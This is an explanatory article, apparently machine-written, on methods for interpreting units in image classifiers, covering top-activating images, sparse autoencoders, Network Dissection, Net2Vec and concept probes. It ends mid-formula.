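# Explaining units in image classifiers with activating inputs, and the unused metadata of simulated worlds

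## Image classifiers, their units and the two ways of probing them

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "bell pepper". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but can seldom tell from the weights alone what a given part of the network contributes. Researchers have therefore borrowed a method from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys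 the artificial counterpart of that experiment. Researchers study a unit, which is one component of the network, instead of a cell, and measure its activation, the number it outputs for a given input, instead of its firing.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Its first layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a patch of weights, for example 5 by 5 for each colour. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). This produces a new grid for each filter, called its activation map, in which high numbers mark where the pixels fit the filter's pattern. A filter and its map make up one channel, and a layer consists of many channels that share the same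 input. The next layer repeats the procedure on the activation maps instead of the colours. Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, a channel responds to its pattern wherever it appears in the picture.

The receptive field of an entry in an activation map is the region of the picture that can affect that entry. It measures 3 by 3 pixels after one 3 by 3 convolution and 5 by 5 after a second. Pooling layers, which shrink each small block of a map to its average or maximum, widen it faster. Deeper channels can therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced this progression through InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves. A later layer, mixed4c, has a channel for cars that responds to windows at the top of its receptive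 field and wheels at the bottom.

At the end, the network condenses the last maps into a list of numbers and computes one weighted sum of them per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores s into probabilities: p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into squares and converts each one into a list of numbers called a patch token. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, divides pictures 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, giving 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. Each layer then updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, a step called attention, and an additional classification token gathers information from the entire picture. The values of a single coordinate across all the patch tokens again form a grid of activations, 24 by 24. But a high value at one patch is weaker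 evidence about location than in an early convolutional layer, because attention lets information from anywhere in the picture reach that patch.

### Neurons, channels, directions and features

Strictly speaking, a neuron is a single entry of an activation map, at one position in one channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that set out many of the techniques for synthesising images, distinguishes neurons from channels. Much of the literature calls a whole channel a neuron because its weights are the same at every position. For example, "neuron 55 of layer mixed4e", a much-discussed unit of InceptionV1, is a channel.

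A direction is more general than a single channel. The activations of all channels at one position form a vector, and a direction assigns a weight to each of them. Its activation is the weighted sum. A single channel is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the rest. These single-channel directions may not carry the meaningful patterns, although *Feature Visualization* reports that they look interpretable more often than random directions do.

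Unit 55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that the unit isn't detecting a subtle property shared by all three, because images synthesised to activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct elements. They call such a unit polysemantic. They also found a plausible origin for polysemantic units. InceptionV1 has a car channel in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. This saves a channel, and later layers can still tell the signals apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

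In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored more, with some interference, when each was rarely active.

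Features can interfere with each other when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. For example, five features can be represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with value 1, A reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two are negative. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negatives to zero leaves only A. But when A and C, which lie on either side of B, are both active, B reads 0.62 while A and C each read 0.19, so the same steps make B alone appear to be active. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. It is less certain whether real classifiers behave like this, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks.

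If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the underlying directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that attempts this. Researchers run the classifier on many images, collect activation vectors v from one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In the simplest version, as *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets it out, an encoder computes the list φ and a decoder the reconstruction v̂:

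φ = ReLU(W_encᵀ(v − b)),  v̂ = W_decᵀφ + b

Training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ‖₁. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises activity so that the SAE represents each vector with few entries. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions keep the largest K entries and set the rest to zero. Each entry of φ is one SAE feature, with its own direction in the layer and its own activation for every input.

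*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies the method to the early layers of that classifier. One channel there responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two features, each for one orientation, and a leftover that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. The leftover weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which supports the suspicion. However, Gorton presents chosen examples and does not claim a systematic survey.

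*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a unit by how similar images are to one another, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the unit. In each of five layers of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of one SAE type scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the number of features. Comparing only the best units favours an SAE with 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, but SAEs with no more features than neurons still reached 0.57 to 0.73. In a user study, people choosing the more uniform of two image sets agreed with the score 79% of the time.

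An SAE feature is only a candidate for a meaningful unit. SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), so no single run yields the definitive set of a network's features. The assumption that features are directions also has counterexamples, including the circular arrangements of temporal concepts in language models that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists among its limitations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on an aircraft classifier and found that several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but polysemantic features and coarse localisation remained.

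### One number per image

To rank images by how strongly they activate a channel, one has to reduce each activation map to one number. The usual choices are the mean and the maximum, and they can disagree. Suppose that a channel produces these maps for two pictures:

```
Picture A        Picture B
0  0  1  0       2  2  2  2
0  8  6  0       2  2  2  2
0  5  4  0       2  2  2  2
0  0  0  0       2  2  2  2
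```

A channel's activations have a mean of 1.5 and a maximum of 8 on picture A, and a mean and maximum of 2 on picture B. Picture A is the better example of what activates the channel if we rank by maximum, but B is better if we rank by mean. The maximum favours a small object that fits the pattern well, while the mean favours a faint texture that covers the picture. One argument for the mean is that some classifiers average each map of the last convolutional layer before they compute the class scores, so the rest of the network receives the mean of each of those maps. The same choice arises for an SAE feature or a transformer coordinate with one activation per position.

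### The gradient with respect to the input

A neural network is, for practical purposes, differentiable, so one can calculate how much an activation would change if a single pixel value rose slightly. The input gradient lists these rates of change, one for every number in the picture. For example, a unit with three inputs might have the activation ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃). At x = (1, 0.2, 0.4), the activation is 1.6 and the gradient is (2, −3, 0.5). Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the activation to 1.8, while raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces it to 1.3. If the sum inside the ReLU were negative, the gradient would be zero and small changes to the inputs would have no effect.

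The gradient for a real picture has as many entries as the picture has numbers, which is over 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. One backward pass through the network calculates them all. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The gradient describes only small changes around one picture, so it generally differs from picture to picture.

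### Two families of methods, and what saliency maps do instead

To probe unit 55 with existing inputs, a researcher runs the classifier on every picture in a collection, records the unit's activation and looks at the pictures that activate it most, which include cats and cars. It may be unclear which part of a picture matters. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the bird, the branch or both could be the cause. The collection may also lack pictures that would have activated the unit more.

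Activation maximisation, the usual way to synthesise inputs, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in small steps along the input gradient to raise a unit's activation. When *Feature Visualization* required several synthetic images for unit 55 to differ from one another, it obtained cats, foxes and cars. Because each step is taken to raise the activation, the images are evidence about what causes the unit to activate, which a correlation across photographs does not provide. Without further constraints, however, the procedure tends to produce noise that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing.

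Saliency maps also use gradients and are easy to confuse with synthetic images, especially because some papers have called both "feature visualisation". A saliency map starts from one given picture and one output, usually the score of the predicted class, and marks the pixels on which that output depends. The simplest form shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical use. If polar bears always appear with snow in the training pictures, the map may show that a "polar bear" classification depends on the snow. This explains one prediction but doesn't show what else would activate unit 55, because the map covers only the given picture. A saliency map can also be computed for an inner unit, where it can help distinguish the bird from the branch, but someone must first find the picture.

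### Pictures with a known world behind them

A simulator is a program that maintains a three-dimensional world, such as a furnished room, and renders the images that a camera in it would take. Metadata is the information the simulator records about the world for each image, including which pixels belong to which object, how far away each surface is, which places an agent could reach and what has happened so far.

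Ranking images and gradient ascent do not require any of this metadata, and Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) remark in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* that such methods leave it unused. This could mean that the methods have no step at which a depth map or a list of past events could be used, or that they have such a step but researchers have not used it because ordinary photographs come without these records.

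## Finding the real images that activate a unit most

Ranking existing pictures is the simpler of the two ways to probe a unit, because it requires only a trained network and a collection of pictures.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the network. The weights stay as training left them, and every picture goes through the same resizing and colour scaling as the training pictures. Otherwise, differences in activation could come from the preparation instead of the content.
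2. Choose a dataset. A common choice is the validation set of ImageNet, which contains 50,000 labelled photographs from 1,000 categories that the network did not see in training.
3. Record one number per picture, usually the maximum or the mean of the activation map. It is worth saving the position of the maximum too, because step 5 needs it.
4. Rank the pictures by this number.
5. Crop each picture to the receptive field of the map entry with the highest activation.
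6. Inspect the top of the ranking, the middle range and the bottom.

The crop is often larger than necessary. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured which pixels matter to a unit. They took the pictures that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different place in every copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. The change in activation showed how much each place mattered. They then centred these results on the position of the highest activation and averaged them over the pictures. In the last pooling layer of one network, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged 72 pixels. That is about 14% of the area, so most of a standard crop may have little to do with the unit.

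"Middle range" can refer to the middle of the ranking or the middle of the activation scale. These usually differ because most pictures activate a typical unit only weakly, so a picture halfway down the ranking may hardly activate it at all. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) use the activation scale, dividing the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into eight equal intervals and examining which kinds of picture fall into each. The upper intervals contain far fewer pictures than the lower ones.

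At the bottom of the ranking, many pictures may tie at exactly zero because of the ReLU, in which case a random sample of them is more informative than the ones the sorting program puts last. But a picture without the unit's pattern can still produce an activation above zero. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) lists 15 channels of GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had identified as object detectors. Each had an activation above zero on between 72% and 97% of the pictures that did not contain its object, though its average activation was 2.4 to 6.2 times as high when the object was present. An activation above zero is therefore weak evidence on its own that the pattern is present, and one has to compare it with the unit's activations on other pictures.

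### A worked example with eight pictures

Suppose that a channel has these maximum activations on eight pictures (the numbers are invented):

| Rank | Picture | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dalmatian on a lawn | 9.1 |
| 2 | Dalmatian puppy on a sofa | 8.7 |
| 3 | Dalmatian on a beach | 8.4 |
| 4 | White dress with black dots | 5.6 |
| 5 | Dominoes on a table | 5.1 |
| 6 | Black Labrador on a lawn | 0.7 |
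| 7 | White poodle on a sofa | 0.4 |
| 8 | Empty beach | 0.0 |

The top three pictures suggest that the channel detects Dalmatians. The crops contain spotted fur, and the backgrounds differ (a lawn, a sofa and a beach), so the background is unlikely to explain the activations. The dogs in the bottom three pictures have no spots and barely activate the channel, which supports this reading and suggests that the spots matter.

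The pictures of the dress and the dominoes contain no dogs, but both produce more than half of the highest activation. "Dark spots on a pale background" therefore fits all eight pictures better than "Dalmatian" does. Comparing the top pictures with the bottom ones could not have distinguished these two explanations, because every spotted thing in those six pictures is a dog.

The new reading doesn't explain why Dalmatians activate the channel more than the dress does. Irregular spots may fit its pattern better than round ones, or fur may also contribute. One could test this by adding pictures of spotted cows and of fabric with irregular blotches. If the fabric produced an activation near 9, the shape of the spots would probably be the reason.

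### Origins

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) searched the ImageNet validation set for the nine highest activations of each channel they displayed. Using nine instead of one showed how much a pattern could vary and still activate the channel. In deeper layers it could vary a great deal. For example, one channel responded to dogs in many different poses.

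Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they ranked about 200,000 pictures by how strongly they activated it and showed the top 60, with the activating regions marked, to paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. The workers named the common theme and picked out the pictures that did not fit. To submit an answer, they also had to reject three obvious misfits planted by the researchers.

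Many units in the scene network had objects as their theme, even though the network was trained without object labels. Fifteen units in its last pooling layer appeared to detect buildings, and six detected lamps, each of a particular type. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects. The workers also judged only the top 0.03% of the pictures, so their judgements measure how uniform the highest-ranked pictures are, but not how a unit responds to the rest.

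*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced a tool that displays the activations in every layer while the network processes a picture or live webcam video. The guide to the software, Yosinski's *deep visualization toolbox*, illustrates it with a unit that responds to car wheels. With a live camera, the user can test a unit on images outside a fixed ranking. Someone who suspects that a unit detects wheels can hold up a toy car, cover its wheels with a hand and watch the activation.

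### When the dataset lacks the decisive picture

If the dots in the worked example had appeared only on Dalmatians, inspecting the images further would not have corrected the first reading. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even a large dataset may lack many informative images, because the number of possible images is so vast.

The top of the ranking changes when the dataset does. Zhou and colleagues mixed about 100,000 photographs of objects with a similar number of scenes and found the 100 pictures with the highest average activation in each layer. In an early layer, objects made up 55% of these pictures for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the class scores, the shares were 78% and 24%. Someone with only object photographs would have missed about three quarters of the pictures that activated the scene network's late layer most. These figures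 are averages over whole layers, so they don't show how many individual units that person would have misread.

A quick check is to compare the unit's highest activation in a random half of the dataset with its highest in the full dataset. If the full dataset's maximum is noticeably higher, a larger collection would probably contain images that activate the unit more strongly. If the two are similar, the dataset could still lack a whole type of image, because adding more street photographs, for example, doesn't add any underwater scenes.

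### When the top pictures hide a second role

A unit may respond to several kinds of image even if only one kind appears among those that activate it most. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) shows eight types of image that activate a classifier's output unit for "grocery store". The top nine images could easily all be of one type.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect on predictions the top pictures leave out. In ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, they set the activation of one channel at a time to zero. For each ImageNet validation picture, they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. They then added up the sizes of these changes, counting both helpful and harmful effects.

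On average, the 15 pictures that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31% and the top half for 77%. If all 50,000 pictures had the same effect, 15 of them would account for 0.03%. A top picture therefore has nearly nine times the effect of an average one, but 15 are too few to account for much of the total. The share also varied with depth, with the top tenth accounting for 12% in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

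The top pictures can reveal what a channel responds to even if they account for only a small share of its effect. If a channel responded to birds at every level of activation, for example, 15 pictures would be enough to identify its meaning. Channel 140 in the last group of layers comes close to this, responding to different types of birds at different levels. By contrast, channel 136's highest activations come from snow and skiing, but its lower ones come mainly from dogs and similar animals. The two roles may be somewhat related, since photographs of sled dogs usually contain snow, but nobody would guess the second from the top pictures.

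Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that striking examples encourage researchers to assume that the examples represent the unit's general behaviour. They recommend checking where each example lies in the distribution of activations. They also object to assuming that a unit with a clear theme must have a distinct role in the network. In an earlier experiment, they penalised networks during training for having units that distinguish strongly between classes. The networks performed largely as well without such units, and some performed better. A coherent set of top images is therefore evidence about what activates a unit, but not about whether the network needs that unit.

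### When properties occur together

In the example of the bird on a branch, the ranking contains the right pictures but doesn't show which part matters. The most direct solution is to look for pictures that have only the bird or only the branch, such as birds in flight and branches without birds. This fails if the dataset has no such pictures.

Zeiler and Fergus instead traced each activation back to the pixels. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them in the reverse pass. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions emphasised the grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

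"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checked its reconstructions by moving a grey square across a picture and recording the channel's total activation at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region the reconstruction emphasised. This is stronger evidence than the reconstruction alone, because it changes the input and measures the result. The experiment also showed that the classifier can depend on a different part of the picture than the strongest channel does. In a picture of a car, that channel responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

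Covering part of an image with a grey square can help show whether a unit responds to a bird or a branch, because the two occupy different pixels. This test can't distinguish a response to the colour of the bird's wing from a response to the density of the wing's pattern, since the square covers both at once.

### Changing a feature and decoding the result

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for SAE features with a method called RecSAEI (Reconstructive SAE Intervention). The method strengthens or weakens a feature inside the network and converts the altered activations back into a picture. For example, if the pattern on a wing becomes denser while its colour stays the same, the feature probably responds to the pattern's density.

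They applied it to two vision transformers: DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text. Each represents a picture by 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers. An SAE then describes each token in the second-to-last layer with 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active. If h is a patch token, z the feature's activation there and w the feature's direction, the altered token is

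h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 leaves the token unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles that contribution. If z is 3, γ = 0 subtracts 3w from the token and γ = 2 adds 3w. Gu and colleagues add this change to the original token instead of using the SAE's own reconstruction, which would introduce errors from other features. They alter only the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The tokens then pass through the rest of the network, and a separate decoder turns them into an image.

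In one example, the top and bottom pictures for a feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which favours the colour explanation.

To test whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues built a benchmark for each encoder on four datasets. Two contain photographs of birds (NABirds and CUB), one contains cars, and the last is ImageNet. They excluded features that were inactive, active too often or active mainly on backgrounds, and randomly chose 1,000 of the rest. For each feature, they found five pairs of held-out pictures that were very similar overall but differed sharply in the feature's activation. The lower activation had to be less than 15% of the higher one. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, received some evidence about the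 feature and predicted which picture in each pair would activate it more. Guessing would give 50%. The accuracies for DINOv3, in per cent, were:

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description of the top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
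| Top and bottom images and interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Bottom images made the largest difference. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 points on NABirds, and adding interventions raised it by another 1.8. Across both encoders, bottom images added between 1.7 and 6.9 points. Interventions then improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Bottom images take almost no extra work to find, since the ranking already contains them, so a researcher should add them before building a decoder.

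The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where adding interventions to the top and bottom images lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error of one accuracy is about 0.6 points, so this drop could be chance. The smallest gains could also be chance, although seven improvements out of eight suggest a small, real benefit. The drop on ImageNet without bottom images, from 74.7% to 71.4% when interventions were added, is less likely to be chance. Gu and colleagues note that coarser categories make the prediction easier, which could explain why interventions help less on ImageNet, but not why they would lower accuracy.

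Errors in the decoded pictures are one possible cause. When Gu and colleagues fed these pictures back into the encoder, the altered feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, the picture is poor evidence about the feature, even if it looks convincing.

Features of the classification token can't be decoded directly, because the decoder accepts only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues instead score each patch feature by multiplying its activation by the target feature's sensitivity to it. They then alter the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring features' directions. 87.0% of these edits produced a change in the intended direction.

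An alternative is to follow the target feature's gradient directly. In one comparison with edits of equal size, this raised the target's activation by 342.5 inside the network, but once the result was decoded into a picture and fed back in, the activation was 18.5 lower than before the edit. A combination of 256 patch features raised it by only 99.8 inside the network, but 33.9 of that increase remained after the same test.

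## Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Measuring how closely a unit follows a concept requires images in which the concept's location is already marked, and a count of the unit's hits and misses across all of them. A gallery of top-activating images isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many Dalmatians leave a supposed Dalmatian channel almost inactive, or how often something else activates it.

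A gallery of top pictures can make a match with a concept look stronger than it is by this count. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, mixed the channels of a layer at random and looked for the mixture that best detected heads. Its top pictures looked highly consistent, but it matched the labelled heads less well over the whole dataset.

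### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores each channel by how well it outlines a concept. The procedure requires no training or gradients.

1. Collect pictures with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole picture.
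2. Run the network on every picture and record the channel's activation map.
3. Find the threshold T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. Each channel has its own threshold, since some channels produce larger numbers than others.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between entries with weighted averages. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the unit mask.
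5. For each concept, add up the pixels that the unit mask M and the concept mask L share in all the pictures, and divide by the total number of pixels that either mask covers. This is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums include only pictures with at least one label of the same category, because the source datasets labelled different things.
6. Call the channel a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and name it after that concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

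Adding up the pixels across pictures before dividing gives large objects more influence. Suppose the two masks share 90 of the 100 pixels they cover in one picture, and 0 of 900 in another. The average of the two IoUs is 0.45, but the IoU over both pictures is 90/1,000 = 0.09.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

Suppose a unit mask covers 200 pixels, a concept mask covers 300, and they share 100. Adding the two areas counts the shared pixels twice, so the union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels. The IoU is therefore 100/400 = 0.25, well above the cut-off.

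A different activation threshold would produce a different unit mask. Here are three possibilities for the same concept mask of 300 pixels (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Unit mask | Shared | Union | IoU | Part of unit mask on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 300 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Medium | 200 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Low | 2,000 | 290 | 2,010 | 0.14 | 15% |

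With the high threshold, the channel doesn't count as a detector, even though its entire mask lies on the concept. A gallery resembles this row because it shows only the places with the highest activations. With the low threshold, the channel counts as a detector even though 85% of its mask lies outside the concept. If the cut-off were 0.2 instead of 0.04, it would count as a detector only with the medium threshold.

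Limiting a mask to 0.5% of positions also limits the score for common concepts, since an IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, a channel whose mask lies entirely within it scores 0.5/20 = 0.025 and fails. With a mask of 1%, the same channel could score 0.05 and pass. A colour that covers more than about an eighth of Broden's pixels therefore can't have a detector under the original settings. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the top 1% when they returned to the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, so their counts aren't directly comparable with those from 2017.

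*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best units they display reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The objection has some force, because two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their area. However, two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, so 0.04 is far above chance for a single comparison. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts for every channel makes chance matches more likely.

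A unit can also have a low IoU because it outlines the right object poorly, even if it is quite informative about whether the object is present. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 classifier trained on scenes has an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used this unit alone to pick out airplanes in ImageNet, a dataset not used to train the network. They classified an image as containing an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4, and reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

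In the 2017 study, using other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for establishing how many units are detectors.

### What the scores showed

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked paid raters whether a phrase described most of a unit's 15 top-activating image patches. The units came from AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on scenes. In its fifth and last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the Network Dissection labels and 82% of the human ones.

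Part of the difference arises because Broden has no label for some patterns, so units that respond to them get a poor label or none. For example, people described one unit in the fourth layer as detecting windows, but the closest match in Broden was the texture "chequered". If a dataset had a label for dogs but none for spots, the channel in the eight-picture example could easily be labelled a dog detector.

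The types of concept that units responded to changed with depth. Zhou and colleagues list 57 interpretable units in the first layer of this network; 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects. In the 2020 study of VGG-16, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

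A network's detectors also depended on its training task. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contained no colour.

*Network Dissection* tests whether individual channels are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, which turned each new unit into a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because later layers can reverse it. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most directions in the layer had a clear meaning.

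This supports studying single channels. It also shows that a layer's score doesn't measure how useful the layer is. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, the classifier reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated channels and 51.9% with the original ones.

### Net2Vec: combining channels

Single channels match concepts better than random mixtures do, but a mixture chosen for a particular concept could be better still. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learn such mixtures from Broden's labels. For each concept, they give every channel k in a layer a weight w_k. At each position, they add the weights of the channels whose activation A_k exceeds the threshold T_k:

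M = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k > T_k])

The term in square brackets is 1 if the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted mask contains the positions where this number is above ½, that is, where the sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a snout channel, 1 for a fur channel and −1.5 for a grass channel. A position where only the fur channel is active belongs to the mask, but one where both fur and grass are active does not, because the sum is −0.5.

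A combination of channels with hundreds of adjustable weights will almost automatically fit the training pictures better than a single channel. Fong and Vedaldi therefore chose the best single channel and learned the weights on one set of pictures, then compared the channel with the combination on another set. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single channel in each layer of AlexNet. "Outlining" means predicting the concept's mask, and "recognising" means deciding whether a picture contains the concept.

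| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Recognising | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Most of the exceptions came from small objects or a lack of examples. In the fifth layer, the combination was worse at recognising 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training pictures.

However, outlining or recognising a concept seldom required the whole layer. In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition required about 50 channels for most types of concept but only about 15 for scenes.

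A single channel could also match several concepts. Channel 66 in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of the channels in the first layer were each the best single channel for outlining at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable in that layer because it has only one channel for every 11 concepts, but many channels in the other layers were not the best match for any concept.

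Fong and Vedaldi also looked beyond the top pictures and found that, for "dog" and "train", the best single channel had an IoU of zero on many pictures containing the object, often because no activation reached the threshold. They recommend ordering the pictures with nonzero IoU from highest to lowest and showing one from each tenth of the range. For "dog" and "airplane", the learned combinations produced sensible masks for most of these examples, while the single channels did so only for those near the top, which are the ones a gallery shows.

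Net2Vec is consistent with the rotation experiment, because a channel can match a concept better than a random direction does and still match it less well than the best direction for that concept.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe predicts a picture's label from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so it needs only a label for each picture, not a mask showing where the concept is. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only the probe, which computes softmax(Wh + b) from the activations h. A probe can also be non-linear, such as a set of decision trees trained on the memory of a navigation agent.

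Alain and Bengio used probes to predict ImageNet classes from different depths of ResNet-50. The error was 99% from the pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The network computes every layer from the pixels, so later layers can't contain more information about the picture than the pixels do. The error falls because a weighted sum can extract the class more easily from later layers. A probe therefore measures how accessible information is, and its failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

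*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a probe to find the direction of a concept chosen by the user. To define "striped", for example, the user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random pictures. The probe, a linear classifier, learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped pictures.

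They then test whether the concept affects a class. For a picture of a zebra, they calculate the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations and multiply it by the CAV:

S = ∇h_zebra · v

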